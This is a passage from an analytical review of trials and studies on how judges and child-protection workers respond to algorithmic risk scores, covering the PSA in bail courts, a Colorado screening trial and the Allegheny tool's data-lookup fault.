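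Nearly all of the change came from people the PSA recommended for release. Judges released 20 percent of them without the PSA and 28 percent with it. Among the others, the rate rose only from 15 to 16 percent. That would fit Albright's idea that a recommendation protects a lenient judge from blame. But even without the PSA, judges already refused to release about 85 percent of the others, so they had less room to become stricter.

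The published figures imply that about 16 percent of people in the group without the PSA and 17 percent in the group with it were arrested again within two years. The difference of less than a percentage point could easily be due to chance. The PSA led to more releases without a detectable rise in new arrests, though the data can't rule out a rise of about 2 percentage points.

The team used similar designs at other sites but does not appear to have published the results. Much older experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia, run before courts had scores like the PSA, tested how bail guidelines affected judges.

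### From risk scores to triage scores

*Triage Score* mainly uses the Utah data to illustrate a proposal. A risk score predicts what a person will do if released, but the judge also needs to know whether bail would change that behavior. A triage score would estimate both.

Suppose three people each have a 40 percent chance of a new arrest if released. Money bail would lower that chance for the first, leave it the same for the second, and raise it for the third, who would lose his job in jail. Suppose also that the court counts a new arrest as a harm of 1 and imposing bail as a harm of 0.2.

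| Chance of arrest if released | Chance of arrest with bail | Cost of release | Cost of bail | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.30 | Bail |
| 40% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 | Release |
| 40% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.70 | Release |

A risk score would rate all three the same. The new framework can also penalize regret, such as the regret of having jailed someone who would have been fine at home. Unlike the Dane County analysis, it allows for people who get into trouble only because of bail, a group the paper calls "backlash".

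Such a score would be hard to build. Researchers can check a risk score against the people judges release, but they never see the same person both released and held on bail. They have to compare similar people who got different decisions, which works only if they know everything that influenced the judge. Utah is a good place to try because judges there decide from a file, and Imai and colleagues obtained those files. They used a language model to turn the police officers' accounts into data, so they could compare cases with similar stories as well as similar records.

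The paper examines how the best policy changes with how heavily a court weighs different harms, but it does not produce a triage score that a court could use. The more weight a court gives to the harm of money bail, the better decisions made with the PSA look, because judges who saw it imposed bail less often. Two people who accept all the trial's results could therefore still disagree about whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah.

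### Interpreting an average effect near zero

A trial may find no average effect on release because the judges ignored the score, because its recommendations matched what they would have done anyway, or because the trial was too small to detect an effect. Each explanation can be checked against the Dane County data.

Commissioners agreed with the PSA more often when they could see it, so they did not ignore it. Prior agreement better explains why the trial detected no overall change in their decisions. They already made the recommended decision in 70 percent of cases, so the PSA could change at most the other 30 percent, and it pushed those decisions in opposite directions. The trial was also small enough that it could easily have missed a true effect of 3 percentage points on the share of signature bonds, although the interim data rule out a change of more than about 4 points.

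The lack of any effect on missed court dates and new arrests probably has other causes. Danser and colleagues suggest that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where rates of missed court dates were surprisingly similar across the scores. Such tools are not very precise anywhere. In the studies covered by a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools, including the PSA, ranked a person who went on to fail above one who did not between 64 and 73 times in 100. If supervision kept people with high scores out of trouble, it could also have made the PSA look less accurate than it was.

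Danser and colleagues' other explanation is that bail itself hardly changes what defendants do. They estimate that it makes a difference for only about 5 percent of them, compared with the 13 percent that the interim analysis suggested for missed court dates. If the PSA changes 6 percent of decisions, and bail matters for 5 percent of the people affected, outcomes change for at most about 3 defendants in 1,000. A trial would need hundreds of thousands of defendants to detect an effect that small. A better score would not help much unless it could identify the few people for whom bail makes a difference.

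In their March 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic risk assessments have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They used targeted rather than exhaustive searches and mostly covered work published between 2010 and 2025, almost all of it from the United States. The Utah results came out three months after the review but are broadly consistent with it, since a 5-point change in the release rate is modest by most standards. That change also means that, for every 10,000 people arrested, judges who saw the PSA released about 530 more without asking for money, an increase of nearly 30 percent.

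## Giving the score to some child-protection cases and not others

Outcomes after either decision are easier to observe in child protection than in bail. A bail trial can't show how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, but a child can arrive in an emergency room whether or not the agency investigated the family, and hospital staff record the injury without knowing the score. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, used such records to follow children in a randomized trial in Colorado. Showing workers the score seems to have changed which children they investigated, but it did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores.

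### The Colorado trial

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of the state's largest counties and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. Three or four teams met each weekday morning to review the reports received since their last meeting. A team usually had about five members, including at least one supervisor, and about 170 workers took part over the whole trial. One member looked up records while another typed notes into a shared document, and the team talked until everyone agreed on a decision. The teams screened in about 30 percent of reports, compared with about half nationally.

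Rhema Vaithianathan's team, which had designed the AFST, also built this tool. It estimates a child's chance of entering foster care within two years, mainly from the household's past contact with child-protection agencies, and shows a score from 1 to 20. It uses no information from the new allegation. The county attached no recommendation or mandatory flag to the score. The estimated chance of removal, shown in a corner of the screen, was less than 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a 15 and 48 percent for a 20. Teams seem to have discussed only the score.

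The first time a household appeared, the software randomly assigned it to have its scores shown or hidden. Children kept that assignment when someone reported them again, and they averaged 2.2 reports each during the trial. After the team heard each allegation read aloud, a worker looked up the report in the tool. If the household was in the comparison group, the screen showed no scores and the team continued its discussion as usual.

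Teams did not have to use the score. When it was available, they wrote it in their notes in at least 73 percent of decisions, and they may have read it in others without writing it down. Grimon and Mills compared all cases assigned to have a score with all cases assigned not to, whether or not the team looked. If they had counted only the cases where teams looked, the two groups might have differed, because a team may be more likely to check the score of a worrying family. Including cases where teams didn't look means the results somewhat understate the effect of reading the score.

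### Fewer hospital visits with the same number of investigations

Teams investigated about the same share of reports with the score as without it. Families received about as many other services, and discussions took about as long. But children had fewer later hospital visits for injuries when teams could see their scores. From 30 days after the first report to mid-2022, there were about 13 such visits per 100 children with the score and about 17 without it, a difference of 21 percent. The 95 percent interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 43 percent lower to 2 percent higher with the score. An earlier version of the paper reported 29 percent fewer visits.

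Grimon and Mills's main measure is a harm index that combines six kinds of hospital visit that can be signs of maltreatment, such as injuries, exposure to drugs, and emergencies that ordinary care could have prevented. Each kind has equal weight, however rare it is. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (interval from almost 0 to 0.10). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children. All six kinds of visit were less common with the score, but a single visit can count as several kinds, so the six results are not separate confirmations.

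Much of the improvement may come from very few children. Without the score, 1.5 percent of children were in the worst 1 percent of the whole sample, compared with 0.6 percent with it, a difference of about 20 children. The index for this worst group ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above average. If the score moved those 20 children from 6 standard deviations above average to average, that alone would account for the entire fall in the index. Grimon and Mills's estimate that the tool saved more public money than it cost also depends on these 20 children. When Grimon and Mills reshuffled the assignments at random, about 4 in 100 reshuffles produced a difference in the index as large as the real one, so chance is an unlikely but not remote explanation.

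If the effect is real, teams must have sent the same number of investigators to families who needed them more. Two comparisons support this:

- **Reports that teams closed.** Children whose reports the teams closed had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen the score. Because chance formed the groups, this suggests that teams with the score were better at recognizing which families were safe. The interval just includes zero, though, and some of these families got a voluntary visit or a later investigation.
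- **Reports that teams sent for investigation.** Investigators, who did not use the score, recorded an injury for 6 percent of children when the team had not seen the score and 11 percent when it had. The interval for that increase runs from about 1 to 9 percentage points. These figures come from the agency's own files, so they don't depend on the hospital data.

The size of the effect is still surprising. Teams investigated only 30 percent of children, so if the whole benefit came from better-chosen investigations, each would have had to prevent about 0.17 standard deviations more harm, on average, than one chosen without the score (0.05 ÷ 0.3). That is more than a third of the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not. An investigation may do that much for a child in serious danger. But estimates that are barely statistically significant are often too large, and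 a smaller true effect would be easier to explain.

### Why high scores did not lead to more investigations

Without the score, Colorado teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, and seeing the score hardly changed that. This looks odd because the score predicted later harm well. Grimon and Mills give several reasons why sensible workers might behave this way.

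Under the law, the new allegation matters more than the family's history. If a caller clearly describes sexual abuse of a child with no history, the agency has to investigate, even if the score is very low. The team should close a report if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even when a long history gives the child a very high score.

The agency also already knows many high-scoring families. In the year before the new report, it had investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest scores, and many high-scoring children had open cases. If a caseworker already visits a family every week, a new investigation may add little. The score does not predict how much another investigation would help. Imai and colleagues' triage score is meant to address a similar problem in bail decisions.

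If the teams had anchored on the score, they should have investigated more high-scoring families and closed more reports with low scores. The trial detected neither change, so the teams' behavior does not look like anchoring. Anchoring could still have shifted the workers' estimates of risk without changing their decisions. In Green and Chen's experiments, a score shifted estimates of loan applicants' risk but not the decisions about them.

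The teams did not ignore the score. They usually wrote it down, although nobody penalized them for skipping it, and they seem to have chosen different children to investigate when they could see it. For 11 percent of the children assigned to have a score, a temporary fault kept it off the screen when a worker tried to look it up. Those children did no better than the comparison group, as one would expect if the benefit came from workers seeing the score, though there were only about 250 of them.

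The trial could also easily have missed a modest tendency to follow the score, such as a rise of 5 or 6 percentage points in investigations of children with scores of 16 or more. There were only 1,320 of these children, and even fewer separate decisions, because siblings on the same report got the same decision. The PSA raised agreement with its recommendations by about 5 or 6 points in Dane County and Utah.

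Decisions about Black children with low scores did move toward the score. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. Teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. Anchoring could produce this change, and so could workers learning that a family had less history than they had assumed. The trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23, perhaps from about a dozen families, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

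### What the teams wrote down

The meeting notes give some idea of how a score could improve decisions without leading to more investigations of high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills used a language program to sort the notes into 131 topics, then tested whether they could tell from the topics if a team had seen the score. Given one report discussed with the score and one without, they could tell which was which about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by guessing, so the score changed the discussions, but not by much.

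The researchers also counted particular words. When they had the score, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, which let them concentrate on what the new call added. For example, a team that sees a 17 knows at once that the family has a long history, and can ask whether the caller is describing something worse than before.

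The benefits also appeared where we would expect them if this explanation were right. When the notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark, the harm index was about 0.10 standard deviations lower with the score than without it. There was no difference when the notes had no such signs. The pattern was similar for discussions of 15 minutes or more, and for children with a recent hospital visit.

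The word counts are weaker evidence than they first appear. The list of time words includes "past", "history" and "last", which a note-taker might use just to describe the score. The change in mentions of siblings and custody could also be due to chance. The researchers filed their plans with the AEA RCT Registry (2020), a public register for economic experiments, and later added that they were particularly interested in words about the severity of the allegation, such as signs of an injury. Their main word counts don't measure severity, apart from a few words about urgency.

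It is also unclear whether the number itself mattered. Seeing any score may have reminded teams to think about the family's past. The original plan would have helped to settle this by showing some teams only the factors behind a score, some only the number, and some both. For practical reasons, the agency asked the researchers to drop the versions that showed the factors.

### What if the score had decided?

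Teams with the score did not favor high-scoring children, so they may have failed to use a good prediction. To check, Grimon and Mills simulated a rule of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, the same share that the teams investigated. They had to simulate it because the law requires investigations of some low-scoring children. They applied the rule to the children whose teams had not seen a score, and gave each child an outcome as follows.

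| What the team did | What the rule would do | Outcome used in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | The child's real outcome |
| Close | Close | The child's real outcome |
| Investigate | Close | The real outcome, as if the investigation had made no difference |
| Close | Investigate | The real outcome minus an assumed benefit, but never better than having no hospital visits |

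Nobody knows how much an investigation reduces later harm, so the researchers tried a range of assumed benefits. Suppose the team closed a report and the child's harm index turned out to be 0.4. If the researchers assume an investigation lowers the index by 0.3, the child's index is 0.1 when the team investigates in the simulation.

These assumptions favor the rule. The simulation counts no harm when the rule closes a report that teams investigated, and it counts a benefit whenever the rule investigates a child they did not. The rule therefore has to do at least as well as teams without the score, so the simulation can't show that it is better than those teams. The simulation can test whether teams with the score did worse than this generous version of the rule, and they did not. Their results were slightly better unless the assumed benefit was larger than a full standard deviation, about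 twice the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not. That difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence supports the claim that handing the decision to the score would probably not have reduced harm further, which is weaker than Grimon and Mills's conclusion that people and the score do better together than either would alone.

A county might instead require an investigation only for the highest scores, as Allegheny County's mandatory flag is meant to do. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports were closed, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score. It was about 0.1 above average when they could, even though they investigated such children no more often. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. On these figures, requiring an investigation of every child with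 a 20 might have helped teams without the score, but it would have added much less for teams that could see it.

The score-only rule would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated, without reducing harm more for either group.

### Changes to the plan and the paper

The researchers listed hospital visits for injuries among dozens of outcomes in their August 2020 plan, before the trial began. They added a more detailed list of hospital outcomes in September 2022, six months after the trial ended but before they had received the hospital records, so they did not choose these outcomes after seeing the data. But the plan did not include a combined harm index, the comparison of the worst 1 percent, or a separate analysis of the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year, whose index fell by slightly more than the full sample's.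 These three results deserve less trust than the figure for injuries, which is itself uncertain.

Later reports and removals from home were also planned outcomes, and neither changed detectably. The trial was too small to show much about removals, since only 2 percent of children entered foster care during it. Grimon and Mills argue that later reports are a poor measure of harm because they depend on who sees the child. Repeat reports from the police, who tend to be reliable, fell by 12.5 percent, and those from schools rose by 7.6 percent, but either change could be due to chance.

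The paper's main finding also changed between drafts. An earlier draft reported that teams with the score became less likely to investigate high-scoring families and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. The researchers called this surprising and warned that such tools could have unintended effects, though they already saw possible benefits for children. The shift was small and could have been due to chance. It disappeared when they removed 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings, where workers did not use the tool. Removing those children is reasonable if reports were equally likely to go to overflow meetings whether or not the score was available. But because the result changed from "less likely" to "no change" after this one decision, it can't support fine distinctions about how workers respond to high scores.

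The point estimates suggest that the score reduced the gaps in harm between disadvantaged groups and other children by half or more. Earlier drafts of the paper reported strong statistical evidence for this, but that evidence came from a software error, and the corrected reductions could be due to chance.

The tool's developers were closely involved in the study. They supplied the scores and the random assignments, and a coding error on their side made a statistical correction necessary for some households. The study also belongs to a research program that Vaithianathan helps lead. But the hospital records came from the state's hospital association, a Princeton University center provided the funding, and Grimon and Mills work at universities in Stockholm and Indiana. Developers take a risk when they support a trial whose outcomes they don't control, but an independent repeat in another county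 would add more confidence than further analysis of the same 4,681 children.

### Trials in Northampton and Douglas counties

In a second trial, giving supervisors a risk score led to more foster-care placements and more services for children at the highest predicted risk, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 reports over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. A random group of cases came with the score alongside the usual records. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

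The laboratory experiments predict this kind of movement, at least for high scores. It could reflect anchoring, or supervisors may have learned something true about families whose files they had no time to read. The trial also found fewer later reports of maltreatment, which favors the second explanation. But foster care takes children out of the homes that callers were worried about, so more placements could reduce later reports even if supervisors chose those children badly. Hospital records, like those in Colorado, would be a better test.

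Douglas County, Colorado, had introduced its score earlier, in February 2019, as a year-long randomized trial, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the tool's developers, the Centre for Social Data Analytics. The Centre's methodology report, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019), describes the evaluation as independent. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman carried it out and later worked with Eiermann and colleagues on how caseworkers respond to scores. In Grimon and Mills's summary of the trial, discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but the data could not show whether children were better off.

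One reason is that the trial randomized teams on each day rather than households, so a family could come up without a score in March and with one in May. If half of the team-days have the score, a family reported twice has a 75 percent chance of being discussed with it at least once, and a family reported three times has an 88 percent chance. After a year, few often-reported families are left that were never discussed with a score, so there is little to compare against. The pandemic also disrupted the follow-up. Assigning the score by team and day is adequate for measuring its effect on a single decision, but the Colorado trial's assignment by household is much better for measuring its effect on later harm to children.

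### Morning meetings and a million investigations

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large western county where, because of a technical problem, the software could display the risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers met at both times and decided the same kinds of report. Using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one person on one report, the researchers measured how the gap between morning and afternoon decisions changed after the county introduced the score.

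This difference-in-differences comparison fails if staff began sending different reports to the morning meetings because the score was available there. For example, a supervisor who wanted a score for a difficult family might have held the report overnight.

With the score, teams investigated fewer low-scoring families. They also sent more of the families they screened in to an assessment, a less intrusive response. Decisions about high-scoring families did not change. Albright's idea about blame would fit this pattern, since a worker blamed for closing a report can point to a low score but not a high one. The effects were small and faded over time, as they did for bail in Kentucky and sentencing in Virginia.

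Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, compared more than a million investigations in 121 counties from before and after the agencies adopted risk tools. These agencies used their tools during investigations, when they decide whether maltreatment took place. After adoption, investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1 percent less often overall. Confirmations fell for low-risk children and rose for high-risk ones, and these changes partly cancelled out in the average, as opposite changes did for signature bonds in Dane County. Confirmations also fell for Black and Hispanic children and rose for poor children.

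Eiermann found no reduction in later confirmed maltreatment. Because he had no random assignment, new managers or budgets that arrived at the same time as the tools could account for some of his results. The effects also varied from county to county, so the results of any single trial may not hold elsewhere.

### Why the responses differ

The table sets the five studies side by side.

| Place | Who had the score | Decision | How decisions changed |
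|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado trial | Teams of about five | Whether to investigate | No detectable shift toward high scores, but apparently different children |
| Douglas County | Teams | Whether to investigate | Some change in investigation rates |
| Western county | Teams of up to four | Whether and how to investigate | Fewer investigations at low scores |
| Northampton County | Supervisors | Which cases need closer scrutiny | More placements and services at the highest scores |
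| 121 counties | Caseworkers and supervisors | Whether to confirm maltreatment | Fewer confirmations at low risk, more at high risk |

High scores changed decisions only in Northampton and the 121 counties, where officials used them for cases already under scrutiny. A hotline team must by law decide mainly on the allegation it has just heard, which the score leaves out. A supervisor considering services or foster care has to think about the child's prospects over months or years, which is closer to what a history-based score predicts. So the stage at which officials see the score may matter more than how much they trust it.

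The follow-up to a high score also differs. In Colorado, a score of 20 triggered nothing. The most common tool in Eiermann's counties flags children whose estimated chance of another confirmed case within a year is above 50 percent. The flag usually leads caseworkers to review what they learned on home visits and a supervisor to review the file separately. Confirmations could rise for these children because of the extra review, even if the score itself swayed neither the caseworkers nor the supervisor.

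Colorado's training also used examples to show workers why they should not decide by the score alone, and at the end of the trial supervisors still knew that it summarized only a family's history. Workers who know what a score leaves out have a reason to concentrate on the missing information. Allegheny County's trainers gave a similar warning, however, so training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

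Limited capacity may also have held the Colorado teams back, and some of the contrast may be due to sample size. Haim and Vaithianathan had 130,000 records, enough to detect shifts at low scores that would have been undetectable among Colorado's 4,681 children.

No county changed only one of these factors, so their effects are mixed together. An agency could isolate the effect of timing by randomly choosing, for each family, whether to show the same score to the hotline team, to the investigation's supervisor, or to nobody.

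## Examining decisions made on a wrong score

None of the trials in courts or at hotlines altered a score, so they can't show what officials do with a wrong one. An agency could hardly justify testing this by giving screeners a false score for a real child, but two accidents had much the same effect. A computing fault gave screeners wrong scores during the AFST's first 17 months, and calculation errors in Maryland gave judges wrong sentencing recommendations.

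### What failed in Allegheny County

The AFST calculates its score while the screener is still working on the report. The software searches the county's databases for facts about each person and feeds them into the two models. Many of these facts are counts, such as the number of earlier reports, or yes-or-no entries, such as whether a parent has been in jail. For some of these facts, the live lookups returned zero or "no" when the records held something else. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the fault by recalculating the inputs later and comparing them with those the software had used.

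Suppose a mother has had four earlier investigations and a stay in jail. If the lookups fail, the models score her as if she had no history, and the screener may see an 11 instead of the 16 that correct inputs would have produced.

The records were undamaged, and screeners could open the mother's file directly in the county's data system and find the four investigations. They had also heard the caller's account. But the tool displayed the score without the facts behind it, so they had no easy way to see that its inputs were wrong.

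Some mismatches had a different cause. Between the call and the recalculation, the county might have learned that another adult was the alleged perpetrator, and the assessed score would then use that person's record. That score includes some hindsight, and the shown score was right for what the county knew when the call came in. The researchers think such changes usually affected the score less than the failed lookups did.

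The same team analyzed the fault again, more carefully, in 2022. De-Arteaga and colleagues then published counts of shown and assessed scores for 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. The counts exclude reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation.

| Shown score | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
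| Lower than the assessed score | 5,836 | 53% |
| Same as the assessed score | 2,458 | 22% |
| Higher than the assessed score | 2,652 | 24% |

Fewer than a quarter of the shown scores were exactly right, but most of the errors were small. Only about 10 percent of cases were off by more than five points on the 20-point scale.

The mandatory flag was much less reliable, because a small error can push a removal score of 18 below the cut-off.

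| | Flag shown | No flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inputs would have produced a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct inputs would not have produced one | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the reports that should have had a flag did not get one. In 223 of them, the screen still showed the correct score. This can happen because the screen shows the higher of the two models' scores. For a child with a removal score of 18 and a new-report score of 19, the screen should show 19 and a flag. If the fault lowers the removal score to 15, the screen still shows 19, but the flag disappears.

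### How screeners responded

The 2020 study found that screeners investigated reports with the same shown score at very different rates, depending on the assessed score. Among reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose assessed score was higher, and only around 30 percent of the others. If they had followed the shown score whether or not it was right, the two rates would have been the same. They also investigated around 30 percent of the reports with the lowest shown scores, but very few of those with the lowest assessed scores.

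Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated reports with overstated scores about as often as reports that correctly had the same score. They investigated 66 percent of all reports with a mandatory flag and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a sign that screeners can spot a mistaken flag, even when a supervisor has to approve the override. But the 2022 data contain only 41 mistaken flags. If the earlier sample had about as many, the true rate for mistaken flags could be anywhere from about 42 to 72 percent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

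The results for missing flags come from many more reports. When a report merited a flag, screeners investigated it at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low.

These figures alone can't show that screeners caught mistakes in the score. Screeners who ignored the AFST and relied on the files and the call would also have investigated the family with four earlier investigations more often than a family with none. Their decisions would have matched the assessed score better than the shown one because the files and the assessed score contain the same facts. Screeners were correcting the tool only if they were also using it, and the evidence that they used it comes from comparing their decisions before and after it was introduced.

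### Before and after the tool

Both studies compared reports from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was introduced, with reports from the following 17 months. They sorted the reports by assessed score because neither the county nor the researchers could work out which scores the faulty system would have shown for the earlier reports.

| | 2020 study | 2022 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reports analyzed | 11,802 | 23,626 |
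| All reports, share investigated | About 45% before and after | 63% before, 57% after |
| Reports that merited a flag, share investigated | 58% before, 71% after | 65% before, 77% after |
| Other reports, share investigated | – | 61% before, 49% after |
| Investigations that led to services | 18% before, 21% after | 14% before, 17% after |
| Investigations connected to an existing case | 19% before, 23% after | 11% before, 16% after |

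The reanalysis does not explain why its investigation rates are so much higher. The two papers describe the same dates and the same exclusions, so they probably applied the exclusions differently. The 2020 paper is unclear about whether its 11,802 reports come from both periods. If they do, and all of them are also in the larger sample, then screeners must have investigated about 76 percent of the reports that the reanalysis added. The added reports may involve families with recent or continuing contact with the county, whom the first study treated as already under investigation.

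The investigation rates therefore depend on which reports are counted, but the change in those rates is nearly the same either way. The rate for reports that merited a flag rose by 13 percentage points in one study and 12 in the other. In the reanalysis, the rate for other reports fell by 12 points, probably because the county can investigate only a limited number of families.

The tool, or something that arrived with it, seems to have caused this change. The relation between assessed scores and investigations was similar in 2015 and in the first seven months of 2016, so the change did not continue an earlier trend. It also appeared when De-Arteaga and colleagues compared only May to July 2016 with December 2016 to February 2017. They skipped the tool's first four months because of a separate problem that made newborns' scores appear as 0.

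The cause of the 12-point rise is less clear. More than two-thirds of the reports that should have shown a flag did not, and screeners investigated them about as often as those that did, so most of the extra investigations must have begun without a flag on the screen. The researchers point out that most of these reports still showed fairly high scores. They also suggest that the tool made screeners pay more attention to a family's history in general, which fits Green and Chen's finding that a score can change how much weight people give to risk. The screeners' training, which came at about the same time, could have had the same effect. Under the last two explanations, screeners would investigate more high-risk families even when the score they saw was too low.

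### The 2022 regression, term by term

Raw rates can be misleading if, for instance, wrong scores are more common in months when teachers make many reports, or among screeners who investigate more readily. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a report changes the chance of an investigation while holding the others fixed. They accounted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation.

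Logistic regression works with the log-odds of an investigation, written here for a probability p:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0. Each coefficient is an amount to add to the log-odds, and the result converts back into a probability. Starting from 50 percent, a coefficient c gives:

new probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−c)

For a coefficient of 0.53, this is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.59), or about 63 percent. The table converts each term in this way.

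| Feature of the report | Coefficient | Chance of investigation, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One more point of assessed score | 0.064 | 52% |
| Came after the tool arrived | −0.620 | 35% |
| One more point of assessed score, extra effect after the tool | −0.002 | 50% |
| Merited a flag | −0.216 | 45% |
| Merited a flag, extra effect after the tool | 1.170 | 76% |
| Shown score too low | 0.530 | 63% |
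| Shown score too high | 0.174 | 54% |
| Flag shown by mistake | 0.721 | 67% |
| Flag missing by mistake | −0.220 | 45% |

The first five terms describe the change that came with the tool. If a report that did not merit a flag had a 50 percent chance of investigation before August 2016, a similar report with a correct score had a 35 percent chance afterward. For a report that merited a flag, the terms −0.620 and 1.170 both apply and sum to 0.55, so its chance rose from 50 to about 63 percent. The extra effect per point is close to zero, so in this model nearly all of the new alignment with the score comes from the group that merited a flag. In a more flexible version of the model, decisions also became more responsive to differences between high scores.

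The last four terms concern errors in the displayed score and compare reports with the same assessed score. Suppose three reports have an assessed score of 14, but the screen shows 14 for the first, 11 for the second and 17 for the third. If screeners followed the displayed score, they would investigate the second report less often than the first, and the third more often. In the regression, they investigated both more often than the first. If the first report has a 50 percent chance of being investigated, the second has about a 63 percent chance (interval 60 to 66) and the third about 54 percent (interval 52 to 57).

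A mistaken flag usually appears with an overstated score. Adding 0.721 and 0.174 gives 0.895, which raises a 50 percent chance to about 71 percent. This would be a large effect, but it is based on the 41 reports with mistaken flags. Its p-value of 0.02 is above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set, so they do not count it as statistically significant, though many studies would. The p-value implies an interval from roughly 54 to 84 percent.

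A missing flag usually comes with an understated score, and the two terms for that combination add up to 0.31. Reports missing their flag were therefore still more likely to be investigated than correctly scored ones, at about 58 percent compared with the 50 percent base.

All of these intervals may be too narrow. Just seven screeners each handled at least 500 reports both before and after the tool was introduced, and together they account for at least 3,500 of the 10,946 later reports. The habits of a few people could therefore have affected the results more than the number of reports suggests. The researchers also found that the model does not fit the data perfectly, though several alternative versions gave similar answers.

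### What investigators decided

The assessed score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove a screener right. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after an investigation began. A social worker visits the family, and the county may then offer services or reopen a closed case. The researchers treated either result as a sign that the investigation was justified. Because investigators never see the AFST score, a wrong score could not have influenced them directly.

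After the tool arrived, about a third of investigations had one of these two results. The numbers in the table combine that baseline with the coefficients from a second regression, which covers only the reports that screeners sent for investigation.

| Type of error | Chance of investigation, from 50% | Chance of services or a reopened case, from one-third |
|---|---|---|
| Shown score too low | 63% | 58% |
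| Shown score too high | 54% | 38% |
| Shown score too high, with a mistaken flag | 71% | 13% |

By this measure, the screeners were right to investigate families more often when their scores were too low, because these families were much more likely to need help. The small increase in investigations of families with overstated scores but no mistaken flag may also have been justified, since these families needed services at least as often as others with the same assessed score.

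Screeners did investigate the mistakenly flagged families more often, and the investigations seldom led to anything. This pattern fits errors of commission, and the researchers describe it as a slight tendency toward automation bias. But the 13 percent comes from even fewer than 41 reports, because screeners closed some of them.

The outcome measure overstates, in one respect, how well the screeners identified children in danger. The fault erased parts of a family's history, including earlier contact with child protection, so families with understated scores are likely to have had cases before. The measure counts reopened cases, which only families with an earlier case can have. Some of the rise from a third to 58 percent may therefore reflect the family's past rather than the child's present danger. Counting only families newly accepted for services would be a cleaner test.

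The high rate may also reflect badly on the screeners. Suppose they investigate 63 of 100 reports with understated scores, and 58 percent of those investigations are justified. Of 100 correctly scored reports, they investigate 50, and a third of those investigations are justified. If so many of the investigated families in the first group needed help, some of the 37 whose reports the screeners closed probably did too. The screeners may have corrected too little for the low scores. The averages don't show whether this happened, because the investigated families may have been much worse off than the ones whose reports the screeners closed.

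### Could the wrong scores still have pulled decisions?

The Allegheny data show that screeners did not blindly follow the score, but a wrong score may still have partly influenced them. For example, a screener who would have placed a family at 16 might have seen an 11 and settled on 13.

The difficulty is that the errors were not random. The fault replaced counts with zero, so it lowered a score substantially only when a family had a long history to erase. If two families both have an assessed score of 16, but the screen shows 11 for one of them, that family may be the more worrying one in ways the assessed score misses. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether the errors were random by trying to predict their size from other facts about each case, and their predictions were clearly better than guessing.

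What the regression measures for understated scores is therefore a mixture of two effects:

measured effect = effect of the family's extra risk − pull of the low score

The extra risk alone might have produced the measured increase from 50 to 63 percent. Or the extra risk might have raised the rate to 70 percent, and the wrong score lowered it by 7 points. In the second case, out of every 100 reports, the wrong score led screeners to close 7 that they would otherwise have investigated, but the comparison would still show the same increase.

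If the score influenced screeners as strongly as it did laboratory participants, an error in it would have only a small effect on their decisions. Green and Chen's participants moved about 0.6 of the way toward the score. A screener who did the same would rate a family three points lower if the score shown was five points too low. Each point of assessed score has a coefficient of 0.064 in the regression, so three points would lower a 50 percent chance of investigation to about 45 percent. An error of two points, which was probably more typical, would lower it only to about 48 percent. These estimates are rough because the coefficient measures how decisions varied with the assessed score, rather than with the score shown on the screen. But the extra risk of families with long histories could easily obscure effects of 2 to 5 percentage points.

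Several details of the results hint at such a pull:

- Overstated scores raised the chance of investigation from 50 to 54 percent, which is about the size that this calculation predicts. In a more flexible model, the effect grew as the overstatement grew, while the share of investigations that led to services stayed about the same. That is hard to explain if screeners were only responding to real risk, though the estimates for large overstatements are imprecise.
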